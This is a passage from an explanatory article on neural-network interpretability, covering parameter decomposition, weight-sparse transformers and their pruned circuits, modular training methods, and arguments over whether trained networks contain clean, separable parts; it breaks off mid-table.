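VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance on Gemma and barely easier on Qwen, and importance cutoffs like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used didn't help. But these results come from a competitor's runs of VPD, which has many settings to get right, including five loss weights, the schedule for $p$ and the adversary's step size. Bushnaq and colleagues published a training recipe but aren't confident that their choice of losses is the best one. Tuning VPD also takes a lot of compute, since the adversary's three adjustments per batch all require gradients through the whole model.

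ASPD also gives up one of VPD's aims, which is to make pieces independently removable. Cao and colleagues tried adding the losses that VPD uses for this, but left them out because their effects were mixed or harmful. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD, so ASPD is close to the kind of replacement that Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to avoid. An intruder test measures whether the texts that activate a piece have something in common, not whether the original model computes its output in those pieces. The comparison is therefore better evidence that VPD is hard to scale than that ASPD has found the model's real parts.

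Some causal evidence for ASPD's pieces comes from a smaller model. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the known circuit that determines which of two people a sentence should name next. They found pieces that matched several of the circuit's steps. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that one of these steps relies on.

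At least one project has followed up on VPD using the original 67-million-parameter model. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, trained the model further through selected subcomponents and got better results after narrowing the selection to the only subcomponent whose label mentioned just German. Bushnaq and colleagues had already edited a subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model writes. Goodfire wants to apply the method to larger models but expects it to need further changes first.

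## The case for training legible networks from the start

VPD needs a second network, five loss terms and an adversary to decompose a trained model. Some researchers think this is the harder approach, and that models should instead be trained so that their computations don't become tangled. In the best-known attempt, from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The hypothesis, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), is that a network will be easier to understand if it has many more neurons than usual but each has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

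### Forcing most weights to zero

Superposition takes a lot of connections. In the earlier example, three concepts shared two neurons as the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Writing the concepts into the neurons takes five nonzero weights, and reading them out takes another five. With one neuron for each concept, writing and reading take three weights each. If neurons are plentiful and nonzero weights are scarce, giving each concept its own neuron is more efficient.

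Gao and colleagues start with an ordinary dense network and, after each training step, keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they keep two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. They also limit activations, but less strictly, leaving a quarter of them nonzero in most parts of the network. They keep one part dense, a table of how often each token follows each other token, because its meaning is obvious and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

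Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels (the coordinates of a token's vector). With GPT-2's usual proportions, that makes about 400 million weights, of which about 400,000 are nonzero in the sparsest case. The models learned only from Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

### Circuits for twenty tasks

To measure how tangled a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether it holds a set or a string.

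For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still does the job. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Every node has a switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the number of active nodes and the task error. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

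At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only a circuit's nodes ruined performance on the task, so the model does depend on them. Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while widening it with the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

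### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

Small circuits can still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day studying each of three circuits that looked simple. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

Two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the token that opened the string. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, a type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is about the same for every token, so the head attends to a quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

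Suppose the detector contributes an attention score of 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening quote then receives $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or about 94%, of the attention. If the classifier is +1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94, which raises the probability of a closing double quote. An opening single quote would give −0.94.

The four central components (the two neurons, the key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of those edges. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following edges, without a task to guide the search. Some of the nodes, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

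### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

Another task is to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The model detects opening brackets, and one attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head promotes `]]` if this average exceeds a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. If the nested list grows until the text has 20 tokens, two brackets give only 0.1, and the model should mistakenly write `]` instead of `]]`. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite mistake, by raising the average to 2/12, or about 0.17, and making the model write `]]`.

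Gao and colleagues found both failures in the complete model, before any pruning. More surprisingly, dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is some of the best evidence that studying a sparse model can help us understand ordinary ones, although two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted also takes an average, but it uses the start marker to correct for length.

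The description of this circuit is less complete than that of the quote circuit. Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They explain only part of how the network does the task with sets and strings. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

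### Expensive models that are hard to scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of the same ability. This is partly because of the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the units suited to scattered nonzero weights. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but don't expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

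They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Even when the model's size was fixed, training it on more text improved its predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

The method is therefore unlikely to produce a leading model directly. Gao says in the forum post announcing the paper, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help people develop a general theory of how such systems think. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

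### Bridges to existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model next to the dense one and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which maps them back.

The sparse model still learns to predict code, and the bridges learn to translate accurately. Two further terms make the models interchangeable partway through a computation:

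$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}))\big) \;+\; \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^{\text{sparse}}))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the dense model's prediction, $h_i$ is a model's activations before layer $i$, and $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the sparse and dense models from that layer onwards. The first term starts in the dense model, crosses the bridge at layer $i$ and finishes in the sparse model. The second starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Training on every mixture of sparse and dense layers would be ideal, but $L$ layers give $2^L$ mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those with a single crossing.

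This makes the method a way of refactoring, with the sparse model as an approximate rewrite of the dense one. The two have to agree at every layer, so the sparse model has less freedom than one that only has to imitate the final output. It could still compute the same activations differently from the dense model within a layer, which is the objection Bushnaq and colleagues raise against transcoders.

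The tests so far are two small demonstrations on one four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers edited the channel that records the quote type in a bridged sparse model. They gave it the value it would have after a single quote, although the text contained a double quote, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that signals whether a line should end in a colon, which also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

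A bridged model might be practical if it had to cover only a narrow kind of text, such as text in which a model deceives or refuses. Other researchers change the existing model instead of using a second one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse while preserving its original prediction loss, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes further training that concentrates the circuit behind one behaviour. But making a trained model sparse doesn't guarantee that it becomes simpler. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but didn't do the same for its computation.

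### Doubts about the pruned circuits

The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits depends on the pruning method finding circuits that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models with about 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

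Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the model had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male, as with Leo. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. The model probably had not learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

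He also found circuits that solved a real task in the wrong way. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the person named first. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the person named second. In 77 successful runs from different random starting points, pruning often found a circuit that did this. The original model can't have worked that way, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender.

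Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training. He switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which made the circuits smaller. He suspects that freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. But freezing nodes at their averages is also a lenient test. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits did much worse when the irrelevant nodes took values from random pieces of training text. In a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, someone who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off, as VPD does with subcomponents. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method, the factor of 16 measures only what this kind of pruning can find.

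### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can check whether sparse models are more readable by studying single weights as well as circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights from the MLP layers without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and collected the places in a text where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

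A good description should cover the tokens where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the description. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1$, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

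The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The test in the last column is the strictest, since a weight passes only if its average score over ten new text samples is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (about 99% zeros) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (about 98% zeros) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
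| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that comparison, sparsity raised the strict rate about sixfold. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed in the sparse models. Most of the nonzero weights in every model still failed, and a passing description identifies only when a weight matters, not what it does there.

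Another successor, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), studied 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On 14 of them, a circuit of 20 neurons gave the right word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Removing the circuit from the model cut the word's probability to a fifth or less on only 11. On some of the others, the model evidently had a second way to reach the same word. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, whereas the OpenAI circuits have to work for a whole task.

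### Training networks to form modules

Weight sparsity aims mainly at legibility. Two other methods reward modularity directly.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took the idea from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and charges for each connection according to its length:

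$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $w$ is a weight and $d$ is the distance between the neurons it connects. A weight of 3 adds a penalty of 12 if the neurons are 4 units apart, but only 3 if they are 1 unit apart. Gradient descent can shrink a weight but can't move a neuron, so every few hundred steps the method also swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer if this would shorten their connections. Swapping is one of the symmetries described earlier, so it leaves the network's output unchanged.

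On small problems, the modules are visible in a drawing of the network. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas that had no inputs in common, it split into two separate parts. The training method also worked for a two-layer transformer on a very simple regression task. Performance usually dropped only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but on one formula the error rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

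The modules are sometimes unexpected. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (where the count starts again from zero after 58) formed three parallel modules that are easy to see. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think the modules vote on the answer.

Golechha and colleagues use a penalty without any geometry. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and calculate the clusterability $C$, the share of the squared weights that stay inside a cluster:

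$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - \lambda C$$

If two clusters each have one neuron on either side, with weights of 3 within clusters and 1 between them, $C$ is $18/20$, or 0.9. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ pushes $C$ towards 1, where the clusters no longer interact.

They first looked for clusters in normally trained networks. In a classifier of small photographs, a standard clustering algorithm reached a $C$ of only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. More clusters gave lower values, and results for Pythia-70m were similar. This supports the view that dividing a trained network into clusters is harder than training it to have them from the start. But nobody can try every possible division of a large layer, so a better one may exist.

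Training with the penalty worked much better, even though the clusters were arbitrary blocks of neurons fixed in advance. The grouping matters little because neurons are interchangeable at the start of training. In the photo classifier, one cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. Circuits in the network trained without the penalty had about 61% more parameters on average. When GPT-2 small was fine-tuned with the penalty on its MLP input matrices, most predictions needed only one or two of four clusters, whereas many needed three or four without the penalty.

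### Whether anyone can choose the right constraint

All these methods build in a guess about what an understandable network looks like. Critics object that a good network has to reflect the structure of the world, which researchers are unlikely to guess. For example, a single small decision tree is easy to read, but random forests, which combine many trees, are not. A weak constraint leaves the network tangled, and a strong but wrong one makes it perform badly. Failure also reveals little about what a better constraint would be.

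In clusterability training, the researcher chooses the number of clusters and makes them equal in size. The penalty then produces that many separate blocks, whether or not the task divides that way.

Defenders reply that a partly correct guess can still help. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few concepts are active at once, and the directions they find are often easier to interpret than neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says his group wanted to add a second assumption, that most concepts don't interact. Zero weights are a simple way to guarantee this. He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

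There is some evidence that researchers can improve such guesses by experiment. Gao and colleagues found that a moderate limit on active neurons helped when combined with weight sparsity, but a stricter limit worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. They also found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This suggests that the constraint doesn't force the network into a completely different solution, though the comparison covers only outputs. They acknowledge that weight sparsity may not be enough, since concepts in their more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

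Training for interpretability could also hide what it was meant to expose. A commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post about using interpretability tools as a training signal, argued that the pressure moves into the parts of a model that nobody understands. Weight sparsity is less exposed to this problem because it restricts every weight matrix directly, regardless of what interpretability tools can detect. The risk returns when researchers choose between training methods by the size of the circuits that pruning finds, and Drori warns against choosing by circuit size and task loss alone.

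Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than advocates of retraining assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that computations in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons.

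## The case that trained networks have no clean parts to find

Decompiling a network or splitting up its weights helps only if the network has simpler parts to find. Some sceptics think a network's complexity comes from the world it has learned about, so no rewriting can remove it. Others think gradient descent builds tangled networks even for simple tasks. A practical objection is that finding all the parts, even if they exist, would take more effort than it is worth.

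### Complexity that comes from the world

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn thinks it obvious that no other kind of model would be simpler than GPT-4 if it predicted human text as well. People often blame the huge arrays of numbers inside AI for making it hard to understand, but text covers everything that exists, could exist or could not exist, and any model that predicts it well has to represent all of that. The known alternatives might even be harder to understand. Brain-like neurons fire at irregular times, and in analog hardware, just reading the strength of one connection could be a major task.

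Suppose a network stores the capitals of 200 countries, and each capital could be any of 1,000 cities. If there is no pattern to exploit, each fact takes about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000$), and the whole list takes about 2,000. Refactoring can't get below this limit, because any program with the same behaviour has to contain those 2,000 bits in some form. However, the program could store them as a table, which is long but easy to read.

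Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability research, raised harder cases in a public debate with Lucius Bushnaq, who later co-developed VPD (Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*). Segerie pointed out that strong chess players memorise what to do in certain endgames. A chess network might do the same, and there may be no short description of what it has memorised. He also doubted that anyone can define everyday concepts exactly, since definitions such as "a human is a featherless biped" always have counterexamples.

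Bushnaq answered that memorised material is relatively easy to deal with because it can be separated out as a database. The hard part is working out how the network finds the right entry. This answer works well for capitals and endgames but less well for concepts. Whatever makes a photograph look like a dog may depend on thousands of weak clues, and is probably neither a list of facts nor a short rule. 1a3orn's argument is strongest there, but 1a3orn predicts only that any such model will be hard to interpret at first. The essay compares today's researchers to astronomers around 1600, whose vast tables of observations looked hopeless but led Kepler to his laws.

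### A short description may still be unreadable

Bushnaq thinks trained networks must have simple structure because they generalise. He argues that if a network has more weights than it had training examples and still does well on new examples, its function must have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. He contrasts GPT-3 with a polynomial that has about as many coefficients as GPT-3 has weights, 175 billion. If the polynomial were fitted to GPT-3's training text, it would fail on new text because all its coefficients would be used to record the training text. GPT-3 handles new text, so Bushnaq concludes that its algorithm has a description shorter than its weights.

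A counting argument shows why length matters. There are at most $2^k$ programs of $k$ bits. If $n$ yes-or-no answers were coin flips, each program would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of getting them all right, so the chance that any of the programs would do so is at most

$$2^k \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{k-n}$$

With $k = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $2^{-900}$. A 100-bit program that fits 1,000 answers therefore almost certainly captures a real pattern, but a program of 1,000 bits or more may fit them perfectly without capturing any pattern.

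This shows that short programs which fit the data can be trusted to generalise. Bushnaq needs the reverse, that whatever generalises is short, which doesn't quite follow. A network could agree with a short program on nearly every input but behave arbitrarily on thousands of inputs that almost never occur. It would generalise very well but have no short exact description. Generalisation therefore suggests, at most, that a short approximate description exists, whereas Bushnaq wants one equivalent to the network.

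His premise also fits large language models poorly. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of weights, and later models have usually trained on many more tokens per weight. A description could be much shorter than the training data and still be as long as the weights.

Bushnaq's second argument comes from singular learning theory, which corrects how statisticians count a model's parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure, adds a penalty of $\log n$ for each parameter when there are $n$ data points. It assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false for networks because of their symmetries. If the best settings form a line instead of a single point, the model counts as having one parameter fewer, and if they form a plane, two fewer. In the two-neuron example from the start, a line of outgoing weights gives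 the same function, so the two weights count as one. Networks can therefore be much simpler than their weight count suggests.

Even an exact short description could be useless to a reader. The training code, training data and random seed together describe any trained network exactly. If the data take up less space than the weights, this description is shorter than the weights, even for a network that has memorised its examples and generalises to nothing. Running the code again reproduces the network without explaining it. Segerie's endgames can also be described briefly, by the rules of chess plus an instruction to search every line of play to the end. This description gives perfect moves in any endgame, but no reasons that a player could learn from.

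A short description doesn't have to be modular either. Using one piece for two jobs, as networks do in superposition, saves space but makes the jobs depend on each other.

Bushnaq expects networks to contain modules, by analogy with a laptop's processor. Its transistors look like a mess in which everything affects everything else, but someone who recovered the program code would find a browser, an operating system and other programs that mostly don't affect each other. He thinks that things that work outside narrow conditions tend to have this kind of structure. One weakness of the analogy is that programmers divide software into parts to make it manageable, while ordinary training rewards only good predictions. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks become modular anyway.

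### Two networks that draw the same skull

Perhaps the most vivid evidence against clean parts comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting a single neuron's output at every pixel shows everything that neuron does.

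One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next generation, which an evolutionary algorithm produced by varying the networks behind them. This network drew a skull, though nobody had set out to draw one. Kumar and colleagues refactored it exactly, rewriting it in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the skull picture.

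The two networks produce pictures of a skull that look identical, but their neurons behave differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons represent the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network has no symmetry until its output layer. Its neurons show irregular patchworks, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. The results were similar for two other pictures and for networks that used only ReLU neurons.

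Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind it. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this structure, and that large models have it too. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

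Both networks have learned the same picture, so the picture can't be what makes one of them messier. This matters for the argument about the world's complexity. The comparison also shows a limit of refactoring, because the clean network that draws the skull isn't necessarily hidden inside the messy one. Replacing the messy network with the clean one would preserve the output without explaining how the messy network produced it.

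One objection is that the trained network may have clean parts that don't line up with individual neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and the patterns still looked disorganised. This check isn't decisive, because perpendicular directions can't separate concepts in superposition. A second test is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on choosing directions along which to view the activations. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't.

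A more serious weakness is that each network learned only one picture. Training on a single skull does little to make a network represent symmetry as a general rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might make the network's structure more unified or only more tangled, and they leave this experiment to others.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm tried to reproduce Picbreeder pictures without people guiding it. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. The skull picture's ancestors became symmetric first, then came to look like a face, and only later like a skull.

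### Signs of entanglement in language models

Nobody can visualise everything a language model does, so Kumar and colleagues look for inconsistent behaviour instead. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three trials with a list of words. It could also draw a man with an extra thumb, but not an ape with one.

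These are a few trials on old models, and the mistakes have other possible explanations. A model with one shared adding mechanism would also fail if it misread the quantities of animals before adding them. Correct answers don't rule out entanglement either. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could be as fractured as GPT-3 and merely cover more cases, as the trained skull does. But if an entangled model can either pass or fail such tests, they can't measure entanglement.

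Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board using many local rules, such as one that applies only when a particular square has just been played and two particular neighbours are occupied. This representation is fractured, because one general rule would be enough. But a person can read each local rule, so a fractured network may be readable even if it is long and repetitive. Someone interpreting the network could describe it faithfully and still not find the single rule that a programmer would have written.

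### Gradient descent can produce tidier networks

Some of the researchers behind the skull comparison have since found a way to make gradient descent produce more regular networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. On one of the Picbreeder pictures, a butterfly, this produced more regular neurons and almost the same image, though the improvement was judged by eye.

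They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. In one ordinary run, it fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. With the added objective, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps as with ordinary training. Faster learning is only indirect evidence of cleaner parts. But the ordinary run also gradually developed highly regular patterns as it learned, so plain gradient descent doesn't always produce a disorganized network. On this small task, the result depended on how long training continued and what it rewarded besides fitting the examples, which supports training for structure more than looking for it afterwards.

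Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what entanglement costs when a network learns something new. In their simplest example, a hand-built network computes the absolute value of $x$ with a single weight $k$ that controls both sides:

$$f(x) = k\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

Researchers repeatedly retrained networks on positive inputs only, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one, and then tested them on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Small image networks gave a similar result.

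The test mainly detects entanglement, though, and can miss fracture. A network with separate weights for the two sides, $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, represents the slope twice, so it is fractured. Training on positive inputs never changes $b$, so the network would forget nothing about the negative side, but it would also fail to apply the new slope there.

Lehman and Stanley also show that clean parts need not be unique. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function matches one section of a repeating triangle wave. One clean network might have a weight that controls the slope, and another a weight that controls the wave's frequency. Both are well organised and fit the data equally well, but they would respond differently to further training. Even the hand-built network lost its symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one.

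### Measuring clusters in trained networks

The skull shows that a network can be tangled, but not how tangled networks usually are. An older line of work tried to measure this from the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. They divided the neurons into clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ and scored the division by its normalised cut:

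$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of each neuron's total connection strength over the cluster. A low score means that most connections stay inside clusters.

For example, suppose a network has two layers of two neurons each, and each cluster contains one neuron from each layer. The weights are 3 within clusters and 1 between them. Each neuron's weights sum to 4, so each cluster has a volume of 8. The connections leaving each cluster have a total weight of 2, so the score is $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$. If each neuron is instead grouped with the one it connects to weakly, the total weight leaving each cluster is 6, and the score rises to 1.5.

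Finding the best division of a large network is impractical, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate method, to divide each network into 12 clusters. They compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The copies contain the same weights, so a lower score for the trained network means training has arranged those weights into clusters.

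Digit and clothing classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 400,000 weights, scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Dividing the neurons at random into 12 equal clusters would give about 11, so there was almost no structure. Nearly every kind of training tested lowered the score, which means the networks became more clusterable. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, were also usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection, with roughly 12 to 144 million weights, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But most medium-sized networks trained on small photographs were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training had included dropout and a later stage that removed most of the weights.

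To check that the score responds to real divisions of labour, Filan and colleagues placed two images side by side and trained networks to add their class numbers modulo 10. Such a network can process the two images separately before combining the results. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies of themselves, than networks trained on pairs from the same class, where no addition was necessary, but their raw scores were no better.

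These results show that training clusters weights more than chance would, but not that the clusters are nearly independent, which is a much higher standard. Golechha and colleagues found that clusters in ordinary networks are highly enmeshed. The score also depends on details that don't affect what a network computes, such as how its ReLU neurons are scaled. Because the method assigns each whole neuron to one cluster, it would miss modules that share neurons through superposition.

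The normalised cut also doesn't measure what the clusters do. If a skill is localised, the neurons that carry it out should matter to the task and respond to related things. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes tests of both properties in image classifiers. One test removed a cluster and measured how much performance fell, and the other generated images to show what the cluster's neurons respond to. Both compared the cluster with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Some clusters were more important or more coherent than the random groups, but others weren't. Skills in these networks therefore seem to be partly localised, and a good cut score alone doesn't identify the clusters that have a clear function.

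### Dividing a classifier by class

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) looks for separate parts in what a network does instead of in how its weights connect. Engineers who split classifiers into reusable modules usually check that accuracy stays the same. The paper argues that this test is too lenient. Most test examples are easy, so two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree about borderline cases.

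Their definition applies to a classifier divided into one component per class. Each component gives a score for its own class, and the highest score wins. If $S_i$ is the set of neurons or other units that component $i$ uses, and $S$ is the set of all units, the division has to meet three conditions:

$$\Pr\big[\hat y'(x) \neq \hat y(x) \,\big|\, x \text{ is borderline}\big] \le 0.1, \qquad \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le 0.5, \qquad \frac{|S_i|}{|S|} \le 0.7$$

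The first condition compares the divided model's answer $\hat y'$ with the original's answer $\hat y$. Borderline inputs are the 20% with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. The second condition limits the overlap between any two components, and the third requires each component to be clearly smaller than the whole. Without the last two conditions, 14 copies of the original network would pass.

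Lee and colleagues find the components by keeping the weights fixed and learning which half of the units to switch off for each class. The training data include inputs they moved very close to a boundary between classes. They tried this on BERT-small, a language model with about 29 million parameters, and on two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, with a little over 20 million each. BERT-small sorted either encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia) or news stories into four (AG News). The table compares their results for BERT-small with those of two existing methods for removing parts of a network.

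| Text and method | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Largest overlap | Passes |
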